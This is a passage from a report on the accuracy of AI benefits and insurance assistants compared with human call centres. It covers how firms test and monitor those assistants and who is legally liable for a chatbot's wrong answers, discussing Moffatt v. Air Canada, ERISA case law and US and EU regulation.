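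In May 2006 the White House disputed GAO's test calls, calling the criteria misleading and objecting that the callers were not real beneficiaries. It cited a random sample of real calls in which 93 percent of answers to people wanting to sign up were accurate. The objection is partly fair, because a test caller asking about an invented mother's prescriptions can't supply her records, and five scripted questions do not represent all calls. GAO warned that its results for the drug-plan centres applied only to the calls it had made. However, CMS officials had told GAO that staff at those centres should be able to answer the questions, and a monitor listening to a real call may accept a partial answer without noticing what the caller needed to know.

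Official standards have relied on such monitoring. After GAO criticised the call centres for providers, CMS raised their accuracy standard from 90 to 93 percent and began checking five calls a month for each employee from January 2005, according to GAO. Five calls without an error cannot rule out an error rate of 45 percent for that employee, though the combined calls from a large centre give a better estimate of its overall rate. In 2006 GAO recommended that CMS monitor both the accuracy and the completeness of the helpline's answers. GAO's December 2008 review relied on documents, helpline data and interviews, and reported that the contractor met the standards for access, such as waiting times. The helpline's test-call results are therefore two decades old. Its staff may have improved a great deal since, so 61 percent is not a reliable measure of the helpline's accuracy today.

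The episode shows that a firm can misjudge its assistant if it holds the assistant and its call centre to different standards. If managers take the call centre's accuracy from lenient monitoring and the assistant's from a strict test, the assistant will look worse than it is. If they test the call centre strictly and the assistant leniently, a poor assistant could pass.

### Is "better than the call centre" the right standard?

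A customer who doesn't get an answer from the assistant has to get it elsewhere, and the alternatives are often poor. If staff get 20 answers in 100 wrong and the assistant gets 10 wrong, an employer that waits for a perfect assistant leaves its employees with twice as many errors in the meantime. People who ask on a Friday night, or whose calls nobody returns, may get no answer at all. This is a strong argument for using an imperfect assistant, and anyone who objects to its mistakes should have to say how many the present arrangement makes.

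The main objection is that the average hides how the errors are distributed. Suppose an assistant handles 20,000 questions about newborns a year, or 55 a day, and after a plan change it gives every parent the old deadline. A call centre whose staff err independently 6.7 percent of the time, the counsellors' average, would give about 1,340 wrong answers over the year. The assistant passes that total on day 25. If the firm finds and fixes the mistake before then, and the assistant is right from then on, the assistant still does less harm over the year than the staff would have. In general, for questions spread evenly over the year, the break-even point is

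days to fix = 365 × h

where h is the staff's error rate on that question. At 2 percent, the firm has about a week. Deadlines for newborns come up all year, but questions about next year's plan arrive mostly in a few weeks of open enrolment, and a mistake that takes 25 days to find could reach nearly everyone who asks.

Human errors also repeat. In 2004, GAO's callers asked the helpline who qualified for a $600 credit towards prescription drugs. Staff answered incorrectly in 55 of 70 calls, generally because they did not look up a second script containing information they needed. A misleading script can cause similar damage to an outdated document in an assistant's store. Other errors are more individual. One representative, asked about power wheelchairs, thought "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength, referred to the boot space in the caller's car.

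A customer can catch one employee's error by asking another employee. If each employee has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, two calls will both produce wrong answers 9 percent of the time. In another 42 percent of cases, one answer will be right and the other wrong, so the caller will know to keep asking. An assistant that works from last year's summary will probably repeat its mistake when asked again. But few people ask twice about an answer they believe, so second calls protect fewer customers than these figures suggest.

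Repetition also makes the assistant's errors easier to fix once they are found, because correcting one document can fix many of them. To correct the same misunderstanding among 500 employees, the firm would have to retrain them all, and it may have no record of what each of them said. Whether repetition helps or hurts overall depends mostly on how fast the firm detects errors, and so on whether it grades enough answers on the topics that matter. A firm that doesn't know how long a wrong deadline would go unnoticed can't claim that its assistant is safer than its staff, even if the assistant's average error rate is lower.

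The result also depends on which call centre the assistant is compared with. An assistant that answered 65 percent of GAO's drug-plan questions accurately and completely would have beaten all ten companies in 2006 and still failed more than a third of callers. Staff with good tools are a harder and fairer comparison than staff answering from memory. In T-Tech's records, about a quarter of the factual claims in human operators' replies could not be fully verified from the sources the assistant had, and about half of the unresolved claims involved missing or incomplete customer records. Operators could see information that the assistant couldn't. For a question like "how much of my deductible is left?", that access may matter more than skill at reading the plan.

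"Better than the call centre" therefore seems a reasonable minimum standard for questions where a mistake is easy to correct, such as how to order an ID card. For enrolment deadlines and exclusions, that standard is too weak on its own, and a firm should also set a maximum error rate in advance, as T-Tech did. The maximum has to depend on the topic. T-Tech's 5 percent may be tolerable for referral bonuses, but with 20,000 questions a year about newborns, it would allow 1,000 families to receive a wrong answer.

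A firm could test whether an assistant meets either standard by having mystery shoppers put the same questions to the assistant and to the firm's staff, who would use their normal tools. Test accounts with invented family and claims records would deal with much of the White House's objection. Graders should apply the same criteria to both, mark omissions separately and count attempts that produce no answer. The firm would need to vary the questions more for the assistant than for the staff, because seventy identically worded calls reach many different employees, while seventy identical messages to an assistant may all get the same answer.

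## Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

Even an assistant that is more accurate than the call centre will tell some parents they have 60 days to enrol a newborn when they have 30, and someone then has to pay for the baby's care. A promise to review answers covers only what the firm does before a customer relies on one, so it doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. An employer could settle that by promising to honour wrong answers, which here would mean enrolling any baby whose parent applied by the date the assistant gave.

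The statements described earlier about Avery, Flimp's chatbot and Avante's Carly all concern checking answers. Avante goes furthest, since it may contact an employee after a poor answer, but that contact does not reopen an enrolment window. A firm that meant to honour wrong answers would say so in its terms of use or, for an employer's plan, in the plan document, so a customer can check there. The firm may instead state there that answers are for information only.

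The Marketplace already has something close to the second promise, because it can give a new enrolment period to people whom an insurer, agent or official helper misinformed. An employer could copy that rule. As an invented example, if a vendor handles 20,000 newborn questions a year, gets 0.1 percent wrong, and a tenth of the misled parents miss a deadline at a cost of $10,000 each, honouring those answers would cost $20,000 a year, or $1 a question. If 5 percent were wrong, the cost would be $50 a question. One premature birth like that of Lauren Bard's daughter could cost far more than $10,000. A vendor that believes its errors are very rare should still be able to offer the promise cheaply, so an employer that asks for it can learn something about how confident the vendor is in its answers.

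### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Without such a promise, the customer has to rely on the law. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer concerns two plane tickets and comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the refund within a week, and did not get it.

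Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat. A representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed claiming it later. The call took place before the flight but did not correct the error, perhaps because Moffatt had no reason to ask about a rule that seemed clear. Three months later, another representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, which would help later customers.

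In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, the tribunal member, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the page the chatbot linked to. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

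Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and made an untrue or misleading statement without reasonable care, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Two sums in the decision are wrong by C$10 each, both against Moffatt. By the tribunal's own method, the damages should have been C$670.88.

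The ruling is weak as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed" in an email to other lawyers (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the airline didn't say what kind of chatbot it used. In the same email discussion, someone asked what the missing contract terms were and whether they would have held up against a consumer. The decision leaves that open, so it doesn't establish that a well-drafted disclaimer would fail.

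It also makes the firm liable only for errors caused by carelessness. In the earlier example, review before sending left 18 wrong answers in 1,000. If a tribunal found that review reasonable, those 18 customers might have no claim. Better review would then reduce the number of wrong answers but make it more likely that the customer bears the loss from each one that remains.

### Later rulings on chatbots

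A German appeal court has since reached a similar result. A cosmetic surgery company's chatbot told people that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claim, even though it had already shut the chatbot down (Eckert, *When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable*, 2026). The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the company responsible regardless of the data the chatbot was trained on (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). It gave permission to appeal the ruling. A consumer organisation brought the case to end a misleading practice, so the court did not decide whether a misled patient could recover money.

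Two other German rulings concern statements to the public. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for a false claim that an association received government funding (OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026)). In June 2026 a court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves" (Schneier and Sanders's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026)). A benefits firm would be making the same defence if it relied on a source link or a banner about AI mistakes.

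DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has filed a lawsuit there claiming that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a case she had settled with the insurer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). We would learn little from that case about an insurer's liability for its own assistant.

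Under California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute whether the AI's answer caused the loss, whether the loss was foreseeable, and how far others were at fault. For example, if a customer missed a deadline after an insurer's AI assistant gave a wrong answer, the insurer couldn't argue that the assistant had acted on its own, but it could argue that the customer would have missed the deadline anyway.

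### Employer plans: the document usually wins

Most Americans with coverage from a private employer are in a worse position than Moffatt. Their plans are governed by the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which doesn't govern the plans of government employers such as Tennessee. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan, so a plan member generally can't sue for negligence under state law and is left with the remedies in ERISA itself.

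An employee's main legal claim under ERISA is for benefits due under the terms of the plan. ERISA also requires the people who run a plan to follow its documents, so an administrator who has given a wrong answer can't simply pay as though it were right. If the plan gives 30 days and the AI assistant said 60, a claim for benefits based on the assistant's answer will normally fail.

The Supreme Court applied the same logic to plan summaries in *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011). In 1998 the insurer CIGNA had replaced its employees' pension, an annuity based on salary and length of service, with a lump sum built up from yearly contributions and interest (SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*). Employees argued that the company's descriptions of the change had misled them. The Court held that summaries give information about the plan but "do not themselves constitute the terms of the plan" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's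 *CIGNA Wins Big in Supreme Court*, 2011). Employees therefore can't claim benefits based on a misleading summary alone. An assistant's answer is usually a paraphrase of the summary, so it is unlikely to have more legal force.

Under the Court's ruling, misled employees can still seek "appropriate equitable relief" through ERISA, meaning remedies that historically came from the separate courts of equity. The opinion discussed several that might apply, two of which matter most when an employee gets a wrong answer.

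#### Estoppel

Estoppel stops someone from going back on a statement that another person relied on. As described in *Amara*, it puts the person who relied on it in the position they would have been in "had the representation been true" (quoted in Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court Time Travels with an ERISA Case*, 2011). For a parent who was told they had 60 days, that would mean cover under the employer's plan.

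The conditions are strict. In *Talasek v. National Oilwell Varco*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required a material misrepresentation, reasonable reliance on it to the employee's detriment, and extraordinary circumstances. The employer had made statements suggesting that the employee had supplemental life insurance, and had deducted payments for it from the employee's pay for months. The claim still failed in October 2021 because it wasn't reasonable to rely on the statements and deductions over the plan's unambiguous text, according to Mealey's (2021). A single chat message is weaker evidence of cover, so a claim based on one would probably fail too.

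A source link could therefore weaken an employee's case. Air Canada lost even though it had linked to the correct page, but an employer could argue that a parent who had a link to a clear 30-day rule had no good reason to believe the limit was 60 days. A link to last year's page 41 might help the parent, who could say that they had checked. The cases above don't settle either point.

#### Breach of fiduciary duty

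The law requires a fiduciary to act carefully and in another person's interest. A plan administrator acts as a fiduciary when it explains the plan to members, according to Nixon Peabody's *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011). The Supreme Court had already found in *Varity v. Howe* (1996) that employees may get equitable relief when a fiduciary misleads them, as the law firm McGuireWoods notes. The most important remedy here is surcharge, a payment by the fiduciary for a loss caused by its breach of duty. Under *Amara*, an employee seeking surcharge must prove actual harm, but not always reliance on the misleading text.

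The closest case to an AI assistant's wrong answer is *Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan*. Deborah Kenseth telephoned her health plan before a stomach operation, and a representative told her it would be covered apart from a $300 copayment. The plan then refused to pay the bills, which came to nearly $78,000. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, focused on two facts: the plan's text was unclear, and the plan had encouraged members to call without warning them that they couldn't rely on the replies. It did not treat a representative's honest mistake as a breach in itself. In 2013 the court held that Kenseth could seek money if she proved a breach and the harm it caused.

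*Kenseth* gives firms a reason to write clearer documents and train their staff, but also to print a warning that nobody should rely on the assistant, even while they tell customers in their marketing that people vouch for it. A customer could argue that the marketing made reliance reasonable, but that may not be enough if the plan document is clear.

Courts also disagree about whether surcharge is available at all. Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Seeks Government View in Ruby Tuesday Benefits Suit* (2026) lists five federal circuits that have allowed it to some degree and two, the Fourth and Sixth, that have not. In the Fourth Circuit case, a mother alleged that her son's employer wrongly refused to cover his heart transplant until a month after he died. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024 (National Law Review, *SCOTUS Declines Review of Fourth Circuit ERISA Surcharge Ruling*, 2024).

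The Sixth Circuit treated *Amara*'s remarks on surcharge as a nonbinding side comment. In August 2026 the federal government told the Supreme Court that this was a mistake and that surcharge can be available against a fiduciary for breach of duty. But the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) advised the Court not to take the case because it involved an unusual type of plan for senior managers. *Amara* therefore settled the rank of plan summaries but left open whether a misled employee can recover money.

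#### The newborn question

Suppose the parent who asked on day 35 applies to the employer on day 58 and receives a refusal a week later, after the Marketplace window has closed.

| Claim | Main obstacle | What it could give the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits under the plan | The plan allows only 30 days | Nothing |
| Estoppel | Relying on a chat message over clear plan text may not be reasonable | Cover, as if the 60 days were true |
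| Surcharge | The parent must prove a fiduciary's breach and actual harm, and some circuits refuse the remedy | Money for the loss that the breach caused |
| Negligence under state law | ERISA generally overrides it | Nothing |

Surcharge would probably pay less than the parent expects. When the parent asked on day 35, the employer's enrolment window had already closed, so a correct answer would have sent them to the Marketplace. If the baby's care cost $60,000 that year, and the family would have paid $13,000 in premiums and other costs with a Marketplace plan, the loss is $47,000. If the parent had asked on day 20, a correct answer would have led them to enrol with the employer, and a court would compare the bills with what the employer's plan would have paid. Either way, the parent needs a record of the question, the answer and the dates. The firm holds that record, so an employee should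 keep a screenshot, as Moffatt did.

The parent would also have to identify a fiduciary. This is easiest if the employer or its plan administrator offers the assistant as the plan's own source of answers. It is less clear whether a vendor that only supplies the software is a fiduciary, and the vendor's contract with the employer may determine which of them ultimately pays.

#### The hospital may have a better claim than the patient

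A hospital that receives a wrong answer can sometimes sue when the patient can't. Before an operation, a California surgery centre called Aetna, the insurer that administered the patient's employer plan. By the centre's account, Aetna said the plan would pay the usual rate for the area rather than the Medicare rate. The plan then paid the Medicare rate, 5 percent of the bill.

On 11 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that ERISA did not block a claim for negligent misrepresentation over that call. In *Healthcare Ally Management of California, LLC v. WSP USA, Inc*, Judge Berzon (2026) reasoned that the centre was outside the relationships ERISA regulates and had no claim of its own under the statute. Plan members do have remedies under ERISA, so they have to use those. The court did not decide whether Aetna was careless, because the case was still at the pleading stage.

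Eight days later the Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that ERISA blocks such claims by out-of-network providers when they arise from an administrator's oral assurances about coverage or payment. The case involved the furniture maker La-Z-Boy (Mayer Brown (2026)). The Fifth, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits agree with the Ninth, according to *Ninth Circuit ruling puts benefits verification calls in legal crosshairs* (Rosanes (2026)). If an AI assistant takes over these calls, the same wrong answer could cost the administrator money in California but not in Ohio. A firm deciding which answers to check most carefully might protect hospitals better than members, because hospitals are more likely to sue.

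### Insurance that people buy themselves

State law, not ERISA, generally governs policies people buy individually, such as home or car insurance. The policy contract still determines what is covered, but a customer has more ways than under ERISA to hold the insurer to what its representative said.

One is the law of agency. An agent's authorized acts bind the insurer, and sometimes so do acts the agent only appears to have authority for. In *Shade Foods* (2000), a California court held that an agent's authority extends to giving an ambiguous term "an interpretation that the insurer itself might reasonably adopt", according to a later ruling quoted by Zalma on Insurance. Suppose a home policy covers "sudden" leaks without defining the word, and an agent tells a customer that this includes a pipe that dripped for two days. The insurer may have to accept that reading. But if the policy excludes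 any leak lasting more than 24 hours, the agent's assurance doesn't change the text, and *Shade Foods* is of little help to the customer.

Courts developed these rules for human agents. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* considers applying apparent authority to customer-service chatbots and argues that a customer could reasonably rely on a company's chatbot to give only accurate information. That argument seems strong where an insurer presents its assistant as the place to ask about cover. It would be weaker if the assistant displayed a clear notice next to the answer that it could not interpret the policy.

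The customer could also claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. This is easier if an employee approved the AI's draft, because the insurer can't call its own employee's email the act of a separate entity. In an invented example from Insurance Journal's training article *Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (2026), an AI drafts an email that promises a customer payment for storm damage the following week, less a $1,000 deductible. Nobody has decided the insurance claim, and the deductible is $5,000. If an employee sends that email and the customer hires a builder because of it, the customer has a written statement from the insurer and an expense that resulted from relying on it.

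A false "no" leaves much less evidence than a false "yes". McGuireWoods' *Insurance Claims Deserve Better Than an Algorithm's Opinion* (2026) warns that a policyholder who believes an AI's "no coverage" answer may never file a claim. The firm has an interest in giving this warning, since it wants such people to consult a lawyer. But a policyholder who never files does bear the whole cost, and probably never learns that there was anything to recover.

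#### Errors-and-omissions cover

Insurance agents and brokers usually carry errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when a client successfully claims that the agent's or broker's professional mistake caused a loss. It protects the agent, and it helps the client only if the agent is liable. Without it, a small agency might be unable to pay a successful claim.

It is often unclear whether these policies cover an AI's mistakes. *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* (Hinton, 2026) cites a RAND study of insurers' filings, which found that the largest group of carriers neither affirms nor excludes coverage for AI. Hinton interviewed Amrish Singh, whose company Liberate supplies AI agents to more than 70 insurers and brokers. Singh thought an airline's mistaken AI email would fall under the airline's errors-and-omissions risk. When asked about wrong coverage, he said, "We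 don't have an answer for it".

Liberate's AI has no licence, so it collects information but does not quote prices. It then passes the customer to a licensed agent, who has to verify the information before committing the insurer to a policy. The agent may catch errors, but if the agent misses one, the customer can hold the agent responsible. An agency that accepts this role should ask its own insurer, before a claim arises, whether the agency's policy covers a mistake that began with the AI.

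### What regulators require

None of the main insurance and AI rules described below requires a person to check every answer about coverage. Most requirements for human involvement apply to decisions.

#### United States

State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. It applies only in states that issue it, and roughly half had done so by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, in proportion to the risk, and to oversee systems they buy from others. A regulator could use it to ask how an insurer tests its assistant and who monitors the answers. The bulletin does not specify whether insurers should use review before sending, escalation, sampled checks or advance approval. It is addressed to insurers,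 so it doesn't directly bind an employer that runs its own assistant.

Older rules may matter more, such as the NAIC's model law on unfair trade practices, which states have adopted in various forms. It prohibits an insurer from misrepresenting the benefits or terms of a policy, whether a person or an AI wrote the statement. But such laws mainly let the regulator act against the insurer, and many states don't let customers sue under them directly.

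California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified health professional, not AI alone, to make the decision when a health plan or insurer denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity. The law applies, for example, when an insurer decides that a patient's twelfth physiotherapy session is unnecessary. But if the insurer's AI assistant wrongly tells the same patient that the plan doesn't cover physiotherapy, the law doesn't require anyone to check the answer, because the insurer hasn't denied a request. Nor does it cover answers about the deadline for enrolling a baby, which don't involve medical necessity.

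The best-known lawsuit over AI in health insurance also concerns denials. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, November 2023) reports that patients accuse the company of using a flawed AI program to refuse care under its Medicare Advantage plans. In March 2026 a federal court ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over significant material about its use of AI, according to *Insurer Lessons From 1st Wave Of GenAI Coverage Rulings* (Polster and Lentini, 2026). A ruling for the patients would not by itself make the company liable for what Avery tells members.

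#### European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In insurance, these are systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health cover. An assistant that only explains what a policy covers is not in that category, but one that also gathers answers to set a customer's premium might be. The Act separately requires firms to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This disclosure does not ensure that the information a chatbot gives, such as a deadline, is correct.

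As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later start for the high-risk rules, so an insurer with a pricing system should check the date in the current text. The delay would not affect an assistant that only answers questions, because the oversight duty would not cover it whichever date applies.

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, which would include most customer-service assistants. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records, test for accuracy and arrange human oversight, all in proportion to the risk. Of these texts, the opinion is the closest to a human-oversight rule for informational answers, but an insurer could comply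 by checking only a sample of answers. EU law on selling insurance also requires information for customers to be fair, clear and not misleading. A customer who has lost money would still usually have to bring a claim under national law to recover it.
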